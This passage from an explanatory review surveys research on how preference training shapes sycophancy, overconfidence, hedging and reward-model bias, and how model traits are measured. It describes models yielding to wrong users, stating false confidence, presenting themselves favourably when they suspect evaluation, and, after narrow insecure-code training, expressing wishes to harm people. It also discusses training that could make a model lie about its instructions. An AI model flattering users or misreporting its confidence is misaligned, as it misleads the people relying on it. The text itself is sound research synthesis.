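Other researchers dispute that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after each training stage for giving in to objections, echoing the user's opinions, and giving flattering advice on personal matters. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what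 they were after preference training.

On OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues saw a rise from 12% to 32%, while Yang and colleagues saw a much smaller one, from 60.5% to 63.8%, on their test of objections. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, and their objections escalated to arguments and citations. That pressure probably made the model give in so often before DPO that DPO had less room to raise the rate.

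The studies agree that another open model, Tülu 3, became less likely to give in to objections during its original preference training. Blank and colleagues then kept Tülu's prompts but had Qwen3-32B write the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, and sycophancy more than doubled compared with the fine-tuned model. So whether preference training raises or lowers sycophancy depends at least partly on which answers the developer pairs.

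Some of the disagreement also comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared a claim placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", with an objection made after the model had answered. Claims before the question already influenced pretrained models, and a professor's claim influenced them more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. The study made ten comparisons between kinds of claim in each of five model lineages and on each of four datasets. In 196 of these 200 comparisons, the kind of claim that had more influence on the pretrained model also had more influence on the finished one.

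The result was different when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave in more often than the pretrained model it came from. The tendency to give in had already increased after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but it grew further in OLMo 2. Filtering only the preference data would therefore miss part of the problem.

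Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead as a measure of sycophancy. A claim changes a model's answer only if its effect is larger than the lead the model's original answer had. Post-training made those leads two to twenty times as large. Post-trained models therefore changed their answers less often when a claim came before the question, even though the claim moved most of them at least as far as it had before post-training. They look less sycophantic by this count mainly because their original answers had larger leads.

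Even if sycophancy appears during supervised fine-tuning, some of it could still come from preference training. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, leading commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training themselves. The main experiments in these studies also used models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to a product like GPT-4o.

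### Separate habits or a selected character

The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately. It gives the best policy for the medicines question, but it doesn't determine how the policy will answer a tax law question that never came up in training. The policy generalises because the same parameters produce all its answers, and researchers have two broad explanations of how this happens.

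One explanation is that training adjusts many features separately and by different amounts. It would make the model a little more direct and a little less hedged, and these changes would carry over to new prompts. On this view, raters who preferred the plain yes in the medicines pair would produce a model that hedges somewhat less about everything.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah develop the other explanation, which they credit to earlier writers. To predict text, a model has to learn to imitate the many people and fictional characters who appear in it. Post-training then selects and refines one such character, or persona, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

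A plain yes to a question about medicines could come from an experienced pharmacist or from an overconfident friend. If training selects the pharmacist, the model should still express doubt about a rare drug, whereas if it selects the friend, the model should sound sure about that too, and perhaps become chattier. The same preference pairs could lead to quite different manners, depending on which character best fits the rest of the data.

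The best evidence for persona selection comes from cases where narrow training had broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests later expressed a wish to harm people. A model trained on outdated bird names said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 19th century. We would hardly expect either result if training had adjusted only coding style or bird names, but both would make sense if the models had taken on the personas of a malicious programmer and a 19th-century writer.

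Researchers have also changed the character implied by the answers while keeping the answers the same. Training on insecure code no longer made the model broadly malicious when the user's prompt explicitly asked for that code. Writing insecure code on request is evidence of following instructions. An explanation based only on features of the answers would predict the same effect whether or not the user asked for insecure code, although one that allowed features to depend on the prompt might account for the difference.

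Studies of models' internal states also support persona selection. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after this kind of harmful training, and turning it up or down changed the misbehaviour. It also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues caution that features learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would find them more often, and the evidence for persona selection would look stronger than it is.

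Other findings fit separate features better than a single character. Blank and colleagues cite studies showing that flattery and sycophantic agreement correspond to independent directions in a model's internal states, so a model could have one without the other. Yao and colleagues looked for three desirable responses to disagreement, including holding firm against an objection that gives no reason and trusting credible sources more. Each response appeared in some models, but no model showed all three. A single well-chosen character would presumably have produced all three.

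The OLMo 3 result fits parts of both explanations. The policy picked up a habit of the model that wrote the preferred answers, even though those answers barely showed it, as if training had selected that model's character. But the policy needed at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the original DPO model, which looks more like many faint differences adding up. Both explanations could also be true, since a persona may itself consist of features that training adjusts together. A model could easily learn to use bold type as a separate habit, because bold type reveals little about a person's character, while readiness to give in to pressure reveals a good deal.

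Most of the evidence for persona selection comes from training on examples of odd or harmful behaviour, not from close pairs that differ in manner. A more relevant test would train a model on pairs that differ only in directness, then measure other traits that tend to accompany directness in people. If those traits also changed, that would favour persona selection.

Whether training selects a character or only adjusts separate features matters for how developers train expressions of doubt. Marks and colleagues consider a model that must keep its instructions secret. They predict that training it to claim ignorance of the instructions would make it more willing to lie in general, so they would train it to decline to reveal them instead. By the same reasoning, raters who reward expressions of doubt about facts the model has learned well would be selecting a character that misreports what it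 knows. If training only adjusts separate features, those raters would just be adding unnecessary hedging.

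## Why preference-trained models sound too sure

A model can sound too sure because its token probabilities are higher than its accuracy, because it states too much confidence when asked, or because it leaves out hedges. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives an example that shows why researchers have to measure these separately. A model reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if every answer reads "The answer is X", a reader who never sees the 70% has no warning that 15 of the answers are wrong.

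### Token probabilities before and after training

Pretrained models' token probabilities are generally well calibrated, and post-training makes their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) traces this finding to Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), among others. Good calibration before post-training is not very surprising, since a model that put 90% on continuations that came up only 60% of the time would be bad at predicting text.

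Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied six newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered four-option questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave the letters A to D. They counted every letter as a separate prediction, so a model also had to give the wrong options suitably low probabilities. They tested the post-trained models both with a plain prompt and with the chat template, the formatting that marks user and assistant text. The table shows their results averaged over the six models.

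| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, plain prompt | 68.1% | 6.2 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 22.0 |

Calibration worsened by very different amounts across models. With the chat template, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the largest Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smallest Gemma. These models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In an earlier study cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2023) named instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes.

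Preference training could damage calibration even if no rater disliked doubt, because optimisation amplifies small differences in score. Suppose that on some set of questions the starting model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the alternative 40%, and the first answer is right 60% of the time. The reward model scores the first answer 0.1 points higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds of 1.5 by e^(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 92%. The more likely answer is the same as before and is still right 60% of the time, so the model's confidence is now 32 percentage points too high.

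### Confidence that a model states

Asking a model to state its confidence does not solve the problem. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the average expected calibration error was 39 points for the pretrained models and 61 for the post-trained ones with the chat template. Both figures are large partly because the researchers asked about all four options in turn, three of which were always wrong. But the pretrained models' 39 points also show that a model can have good token probabilities and still state its confidence poorly.

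The researchers then presented the same answer either as part of the user's message or as the assistant's own earlier reply. The models' stated confidence percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. The difference was 27 points when the models used phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

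Each question has four options and only one can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. For answers presented as the assistant's, the total averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. For answers presented as the user's, it was between 135% and 243%.

In the multiple-choice test, the researchers put each option into the assistant's reply themselves, so some of the model's "own answers" were ones it would never have picked. But the pattern also held on open-ended questions. Sycophancy should have had the opposite effect, making the model surer of the user's answers. The pattern also suggests a simple remedy, in which a user pastes the model's answer into a new message as if it were their own and asks how likely it is to be right.

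*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of preference training. It compared a Llama 3 model before and after reinforcement learning, and a Tulu 2 model before and after DPO. Each model answered common-sense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training and bunched near the top of the scale afterwards.

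How much harm this did is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning raised calibration error, but in their results for Llama, expected calibration error was lower after reinforcement learning than in the fine-tuned model in nine of twelve comparisons. Accuracy also rose in all nine, and a model whose confidence scores are always near-certain becomes better calibrated simply by getting more questions right.

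If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that sum was 98.5% for the fine-tuned Llama model when it showed its working, and 99.6% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model's confidence was already close to 100%, so preference training could raise it very little on this test.

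### Hedges that users never see

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how language models express confidence in words. They gave nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the prompt did not mention confidence, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. The questions can be answered with just a letter, so this figure probably understates how often the same models hedged in conversation.

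When the prompt asked for a level of certainty, 65% of answers included one. Across all but the plainest prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The wording carried some information, since answers expressing certainty were right 53% of the time and those expressing doubt 32%. But "I'm certain" is not much use to a reader when nearly half of such answers are wrong. The GPT and Llama chat models expressed certainty much more often than doubt, while Claude 2 was more balanced and two of the smaller models expressed doubt more often.

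Zhou and colleagues then examined pretrained models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and preference datasets to find where the confidence came from. They identified training on human feedback as a key contributor and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. But this training doesn't always make models sound too sure. OpenAI had asked InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility, and InstructGPT hedged too much.

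A missing hedge matters because readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In one experiment, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about as often when the answer was a plain statement. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

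Other participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. One group saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Their scores dropped and stayed lower in the later rounds, when the confidence of the wording again matched the accuracy of the answers.

### How assertive wording hides errors

Raters might favour confident answers because they like the tone, or because they notice fewer mistakes in them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found evidence for the second explanation. They had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make a model respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if it knew it well.

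One group of online workers marked errors in the answers, another rated overall quality and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a subset of the answers for errors themselves. The workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the workers thought there were more. The cautious answers probably had fewer because they were shorter and claimed less.

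Raters who care only about accuracy can still produce data that reward assertiveness. Suppose two answers to a question about medicines both give a wrong dose, but one is hedged and the other is assertive. Raters notice the error half the time in the hedged answer and a quarter of the time in the assertive one. If they notice an error in only one answer, they reject it; otherwise, they choose at random. They then prefer the assertive answer 62.5% of the time, although both answers are wrong.

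- They notice only the hedged answer's error in 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of cases.
- They notice only the assertive answer's error in 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% of cases.
- They toss a coin in the remaining 50%.

The assertive answer therefore wins 37.5% + 25% = 62.5% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model would learn to score assertive wording higher by ln(0.625 / 0.375), or about 0.5 points, even though no rater preferred that wording for its own sake.

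Assertiveness and rated quality were strongly correlated (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness could raise the ratings, or good answers may simply come across as assertive. They also report, as preliminary evidence about training, that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than the other models in the study at the same level of rated quality. But those models came from other companies and differed from Llama 2 in many ways, so this is weak evidence that preference training was responsible.

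### The same answer with a different confidence score

A reward model trained on such choices could pass the bias on to the policy. To test for it, Leng and colleagues took answers from RewardBench and added a system prompt that asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They attached a random low score (0 to 3) or a random high score (7 to 10) to each answer. When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair.

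In another version of the test, the better answer got a randomly chosen low confidence score and the worse answer got a randomly chosen high one. The reward models then ranked the worse answer first much more often than they had without scores, which shows that the scores could outweigh differences in quality that the models could otherwise detect.

Raters probably did not teach this preference directly. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack prompts that ask for a confidence score and answers that give one. The reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps raters' choices between assertive and hesitant prose, or associations in the base language model.

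Leng and colleagues also tested how the bias affects training. They kept the original reward model, used about 20,000 prompts, and added the request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn ones. On the common-sense questions, accuracy plus ECE was about 93% for the fine-tuned Llama model, 94% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 99.7% after reinforcement learning with the added requests.

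The confidence scores also became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It fell from 0.59 in the fine-tuned model to 0.51. This is the best evidence here that reward models can cause overconfidence, because the policy's stated confidence went to the top of the scale once the reward model could score it.

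### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, using the loss

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

Here r(chosen, high) is the score of the chosen answer with high confidence attached, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The loss is small when high confidence raises the score of a chosen answer and lowers the score of a rejected one. A reward model that adds 1 point for high confidence on every answer has a loss of 0.313 + 1.313 ≈ 1.63. The loss is 1.39 if the model ignores confidence, and 0.63 if it adds 1 point for high confidence on chosen answers and subtracts 1 point for it on rejected answers.

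After this retraining, a reward model for Llama scored rejected answers higher when they came with low confidence. Its rankings of ordinary answers, without confidence scores, hardly changed. On GSM8K, the policy trained with it had an ECE 6.44 points lower and an accuracy 2.73 points higher. Judging by the accuracy figures, the baseline was the policy trained on the same prompts with the original reward model.

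The other correction leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. The researchers remove the confidence statement from an answer, score what is left, and compare that score with a running average of recent scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose r is 1 and the average score is 0.4. The reward is 1 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.48 if the model states 90% confidence, and 1 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52 if it states 10%. For an answer that scores 0, which is below average, lower confidence gets the higher reward. The reward is −0.32 at 90% confidence and +0.32 at 10%.

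On the common-sense questions, this adjustment cut Llama's ECE to 4.6 points, from 17.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning. AUC barely moved, from 0.582 to 0.584. So Llama's average confidence fell closer to its accuracy, but the model got no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With direct answers, neither correction raised Llama's AUC above 0.61 on any of the six test sets.

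A version for DPO, which adds the confidence terms above to the usual DPO loss, did better on that point. On GSM8K, with the working shown, a Mistral model trained this way had an ECE of 18.9 points and an AUC of 0.72, compared with 34.6 points and 0.60 for ordinary DPO on the same additional data. On a set of science questions, however, the version with confidence terms had the higher ECE.

Both corrections use reward as a stand-in for correctness. They need no answer key, but they can only be as accurate as the reward model. If a direct but wrong answer about the two medicines scores 1 when the average is 0.4, the adjusted reward is 1.48 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.52 if it states 10%. Training would then push the model to state higher confidence in the wrong answer.

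The adjusted reward also gives a model no incentive to state moderate confidence, even when it is 60% sure. Because the reward is linear in s, it is always highest at 100% confidence for an answer the model expects to score above average, and at 0% for one it expects to score below average. Rewards based on checked answers can avoid both problems.

### Where reward models rank a hedged answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether newer reward models still penalise answers that express doubt. They chose three Skywork models, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.

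They began by stating that a reward model capable of doing a task should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the same order.

Every hedged answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four sets covering general knowledge, school mathematics and reasoning.

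The reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, which is the reverse of the correct order. On the mathematics questions, the top-ranked Skywork model scored the hedged version higher only 0.7% of the time. There were exceptions, such as the Allen Institute's model, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

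Hedging could also push a correct answer below a wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6 percentage points on average. The older model lost 9.4 points, and the other four lost between 22.6 and 30.6. On the mathematics questions, the top-ranked model scored the unhedged wrong answer higher almost three times in four.

These answers were only a sentence long, so the hedge made up most of the text. A brief "I think" in a long reply would presumably matter less. No people judged the same pairs, so the experiment does not show how much the reward models exaggerated human preferences.

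### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias without retraining. The researchers averaged the reward model's internal states, the long lists of numbers behind its scores, for several hundred hedged answers, did the same for direct ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly captures hedging. They then removed the part of each answer's state h that lies along p:

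new h = h − (p · h) × p

Suppose the state has only two numbers, the first represents hedging, and the score is −0.5 times the first number plus the second. A hedged answer with state (3, 4) scores 2.5, and a direct one with state (1, 4) scores 3.5. Removing the hedging direction sets the first number to 0 in both states, so both answers score 4 and the hedge no longer affects the ranking.

In the real models, the correction reduced the average penalty for hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Where the correction changed a ranking on that test, GPT-5.1 judged that the newly preferred answers expressed more uncertainty. The effect therefore carried over to texts unlike the one-line answers used to find the direction.

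Before the correction, on one set of reasoning tasks, the Allen Institute's reward model scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one 98% of the time on questions it could rank correctly, and 91% of the time on those it could not. After it, the figures were 62% and 33%. The model's internal states evidently held some information about which questions were difficult for it, but a general preference for directness had obscured it.

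Removing too much can destroy such information. In another test, the researchers labelled answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and measured how closely each reward model's preferred label correlated with whether the answer was correct. For one Skywork model, removing the directions linked to these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the top-ranked model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half as much left the correlation unchanged.

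### Length, style and the biases that resisted

Developers can overcorrect when they train a reward model not to favor long answers. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong solution to a mathematics problem and a correct one that was either about as long or more than twice as long. The older model picked the correct solution 50% of the time when the lengths were similar and 84% when the correct one was longer, so it was mostly rewarding length. The Allen Institute's model picked it 81% of the time when the lengths were similar and 56% when the correct one was longer.

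The newer models' developers selected training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Removing a direction for length lowered the older model's figure for long solutions to 47%, about chance, and raised the Allen Institute model's to 76%. A developer who adds examples in which hedged answers are ranked higher could overcorrect in the same way. Removing a direction also reduced the preference for options in a particular list position in some reward models, but not all.

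Agreement with users was harder to remove. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward models had ranked correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. When the researchers removed a direction for agreement, they mostly lost helpful agreement too. On the mathematics questions, the Allen Institute's model agreed with correct suggestions 96% of the time before the removal and 28% after, and it agreed with wrong suggestions more often. Agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong probably look similar inside the model.

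The researchers also found that scores depend on which language model an answer resembles. For ten language models, they measured how much more likely a text was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the text's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but for each reward model some reached 0.2 to 0.4. This sensitivity to style depends on the prompt and overlaps with content, so the researchers do not expect any single direction to remove it. It may be related to how OLMo 3 picked up sycophancy from the model that wrote its preferred answers.

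All of these tests measured reward models. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected scores, so their results don't show how much less overconfident the resulting assistant would be.

### How far the raters are to blame

In Hosking and colleagues' ratings, factual errors lowered an answer's overall score, though much less than a refusal did. Developers can also reward correctness separately, as OpenAI does. DeVilling goes furthest in criticising raters, arguing that people reward fluent, confident answers and penalise admissions of ignorance, so truth has no influence on the reward at all. The evidence supports a weaker claim than this. His argument is philosophical, and he collected no data.

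Preferring a direct answer is often reasonable, and the ranking that Fein and colleagues propose puts a direct correct answer first. Suppose a direct right answer is worth 1 to the user and a hedged right answer 0.8, while a hedged wrong answer costs 0.5 and a direct wrong one costs 1. A rater who cannot check the medicines answer but knows that the model is right 90% of the time on such questions should choose the direct version:

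direct: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.80

hedged: 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67

If the model is right only 60% of the time, the direct answer is worth 0.20 and the hedged one 0.28, so the rater should choose the hedge. With these values, the direct answer becomes the better choice when accuracy is above about 71%.

The preference record shows that the direct answer won, but leaves out the 90% that made it a good choice. A reward model can then reward directness just as much on questions where the policy is usually wrong. Fein and colleagues found something close to this. Before their correction, most of the reward models favoured direct answers almost regardless of whether they could rank the answers correctly. More careful raters would help by penalising more confident mistakes, but the reward model would still have to learn which questions call for doubt.

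Raters are also sometimes right to reject hedging. The figures from public preference datasets don't separate honest doubt from evasion, and the two often occur together. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound cautious and uncertain, the share of answers that refused a reasonable request rose from 3.5% to 24%. A rater who saw many such answers could reasonably learn to distrust cautious wording, and a developer who rewarded caution everywhere would get more refusals along with the honest doubt.

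## How perceived and actual traits are measured in a finished model

After changing the preference data or the reward, a developer can check the effect on the finished model by asking the model about itself, testing how it behaves, having AI judges compare its answers with another model's, or collecting people's votes. These methods can give different results for the same model, partly because some measure how it acts and others measure how it comes across.

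### Questionnaires that a model fills in

The easiest method is to give the model a personality questionnaire written for people. Most studies use the Big Five, which covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates how well statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" describe it, and the researcher combines the ratings into a score for each trait.

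Language models often answer personality questionnaires inconsistently. According to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted, which is highly unusual in people. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli tested whether scores stay the same when the prompt changes but its meaning does not, and concluded in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* that the scores are unreliable. Models also seem to present themselves favorably. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes earlier work in which several families of models gave more socially desirable answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating them.

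Post-training makes a model's scores on personality questionnaires steadier. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to six small open models before and after post-training. They repeated each question 27 times, varying the system prompt and the randomness of the sampling. The post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their Big Five scores varied 40% less. The models may only have learned a standard way of describing themselves, so steadier scores don't establish that they have stable traits.

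### Self-reports against behaviour

To see whether models act as they describe themselves, Han and colleagues put 12 post-trained models through tests adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- **Social bias:** it matches words linked to two social groups, such as typically Black and White names, with good or bad attributes.
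- **Honesty:** it answers factual questions, half of them containing invented things, and states its confidence. It then reviews the answer and states its confidence again.
- **Sycophancy:** it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion in front of it.

Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists have found in people, about what would be expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed their sycophancy.

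The researchers tested whether each model behaved differently in settings where it reported more of a trait. If a model describes itself in nearly the same way every time, this analysis has little variation to use. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model that calls itself kinder than its rivals is actually kinder.

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) compared self-reports with judged behavior across models, and the two matched poorly there too. Eight models rated their own kindness from 1 to 7 and judged one another's answers without knowing which model had written them. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score but came sixth in the judging, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score and came third.

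Self-reports are also a weak guide to how a chatbot comes across. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, created 500 chatbots with different personalities and had people talk to them. The chatbots' descriptions of themselves correlated only weakly with both users' impressions of their personalities and the quality of the conversations.

The questionnaire may be part of the problem. Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the Big Five with questions about the exact behaviour under test, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. They gave 11 models the questions and the behaviour test in the same conversation. The table shows the correlations between what the models reported and what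 they did.

| Behaviour | Specific questions |
|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 |
| Social bias | −0.59 |

On honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, the best Big Five trait reached a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07. Models gave more stereotyped answers in the runs where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, which is why the correlation for bias is negative. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. But developers can use such a questionnaire only if they know in advance which behaviours reverse, and the results also differ between models. Across the four tasks, the average correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

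In a single conversation, a model can also see its earlier answers and simply stay consistent with them. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy after being asked only to evaluate it, so asking the questions changed the behaviour. When they put the questions and the test in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour held for bias and honesty but largely disappeared for sycophancy. Sycophantic behaviour itself did not carry over from one conversation to the next, so on this test sycophancy looks more like a reaction to the conversation than a stable trait.

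Tests of behaviour also have faults. A model that reports 95% confidence both before and after reviewing an answer is perfectly consistent, however often it is wrong. The dilemmas in the sycophancy test have no correct answer, so a changed answer may reflect either yielding to pressure or a reasonable response to the user's argument. A card game is also very different from the questions people usually ask an assistant. Some tests are closer to ordinary answers. In one described in Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a model adopts one of two traits without stating which, and an AI judge identifies it.

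### AI judges and differences nobody listed

Findeis and colleagues used an AI judge to compare models' answers. This method works on ordinary prompts and doesn't rely on models' descriptions of themselves. But it only measures a model's traits relative to another model's, and it misses any trait outside its fixed list of 40.

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, built a system that writes its own list. A "vibe", in their terms, is any dimension on which people can see that two texts differ, such as formal against friendly. The input is a set of prompts with answers from two models and, where available, people's preferences. The system then works in rounds:

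1. GPT-4o reads 20 examples in small batches and proposes differences between the two models.
2. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, score each pair 1 if the first model's answer has more of the quality, −1 if it has less and 0 if there is no difference.
3. The program drops any difference on which the two judges agree too little (Cohen's kappa below 0.2) or which barely separates the models.
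4. GPT-4o looks at the pairs where the remaining differences failed to show which model wrote which answer, and proposes new ones.

The separation score is the average score over all pairs. If the first model is friendlier in 40 of 100 pairs, less friendly in 25 and equal in 35, the score is (40 − 25) / 100 = 0.15. The cut-off is 0.05.

In votes from LMArena, the system found that Llama-3-70b was funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, used more typographic emphasis and was more willing to give controversial answers. GPT-4 and Claude commented more on ethics and on their own limitations. From these differences, the system could identify which model wrote an answer 80% of the time, but could predict which answer people preferred only 61% of the time.

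Dunlap and colleagues also checked the system against a list of differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones that 200 people had drawn up in an earlier study. The system found most of them but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it answers the literal question when people would recognize the intent behind it. The researchers attribute these misses to GPT-4o, which proposed the differences and probably shared these weaknesses. This is a serious gap in measuring traits, because readers of a confident answer need to know if it may contain invented facts.

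### Models that judge one another

*EigenBench* is meant for traits that reasonable judges disagree about, such as kindness. Chang and colleagues start with a group of models, a set of everyday questions and a short list of criteria for the trait, called a constitution. Two models answer a question without being told that their answers will be judged. Another model, which isn't told who wrote the answers, receives the constitution, comments on each answer separately, and then picks the better one or declares a tie.

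The researchers fit these verdicts with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and for judges who read the constitution differently. From this they calculate T_ij, the share of its trust that judge i gives to model j. Each judge's shares add up to 1. The final score of model j is

t_j = t_1 × T_1j + t_2 × T_2j + ... + t_N × T_Nj

Each judge's judgments count in proportion to its own score. Only one set of scores that adds up to 1 satisfies this rule, so the scores are well defined even though the rule sounds circular. If the role of judge rotated, with each judge passing it to the model whose answer it judged best, a model's score would be the share of time it spent as judge.

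Suppose judges A and B both give A 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, while C gives A 0.2, B 0.3 and itself 0.5. A plain average gives A 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. The weighted scores are 0.41 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.29 for C, because the low scores C receives from A and B reduce the weight of the score it gives itself.

The weighting can also reward a model for scoring itself highly. If C gives 0.7 to itself, 0.1 to A and 0.2 to B, A and C tie at 0.37 in the plain average. The weighted scores are 0.40 for C, 0.34 for A and 0.26 for B, so C comes first although both other judges put it last. Hiding the writers' names makes this less likely, but a model could still favour answers written in its own style.

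The weighting is based on the assumption that models with more of a trait judge it better. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness but doubtful for plain speaking. *Side Effects of Character Training* used the method on models trained to have particular characters. It raises the same doubt about models trained to be harmful and suggests weighting all judges equally in that case. The assumption also looks weak for confidence, since an overconfident model would presumably be a poor judge of whether another model's doubt was justified.

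Chang and colleagues tested the method on graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key. Turning the resulting ranking into the ranking by actual accuracy would take 12 swaps of neighbouring models, out of a maximum of 105. This is impressive, but scientific knowledge helps a model both answer and judge, whereas it is doubtful that having a good manner helps a model judge manner.

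The researchers also combined five models with five system prompts, such as an empathetic and a corporate one. The prompt explained 79% of the variation in scores and the model 21%, though this split depends on how different the chosen prompts were. Still, a trait score describes a model under particular instructions, so a company that adds its own system prompt may get a different assistant from the one measured.

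### Votes with a correction for style

LMArena ranks models by visitors' votes. Visitors who vote for a longer, better formatted answer may prefer its content, length or layout, and a developer can raise a model's rank by changing only the layout.

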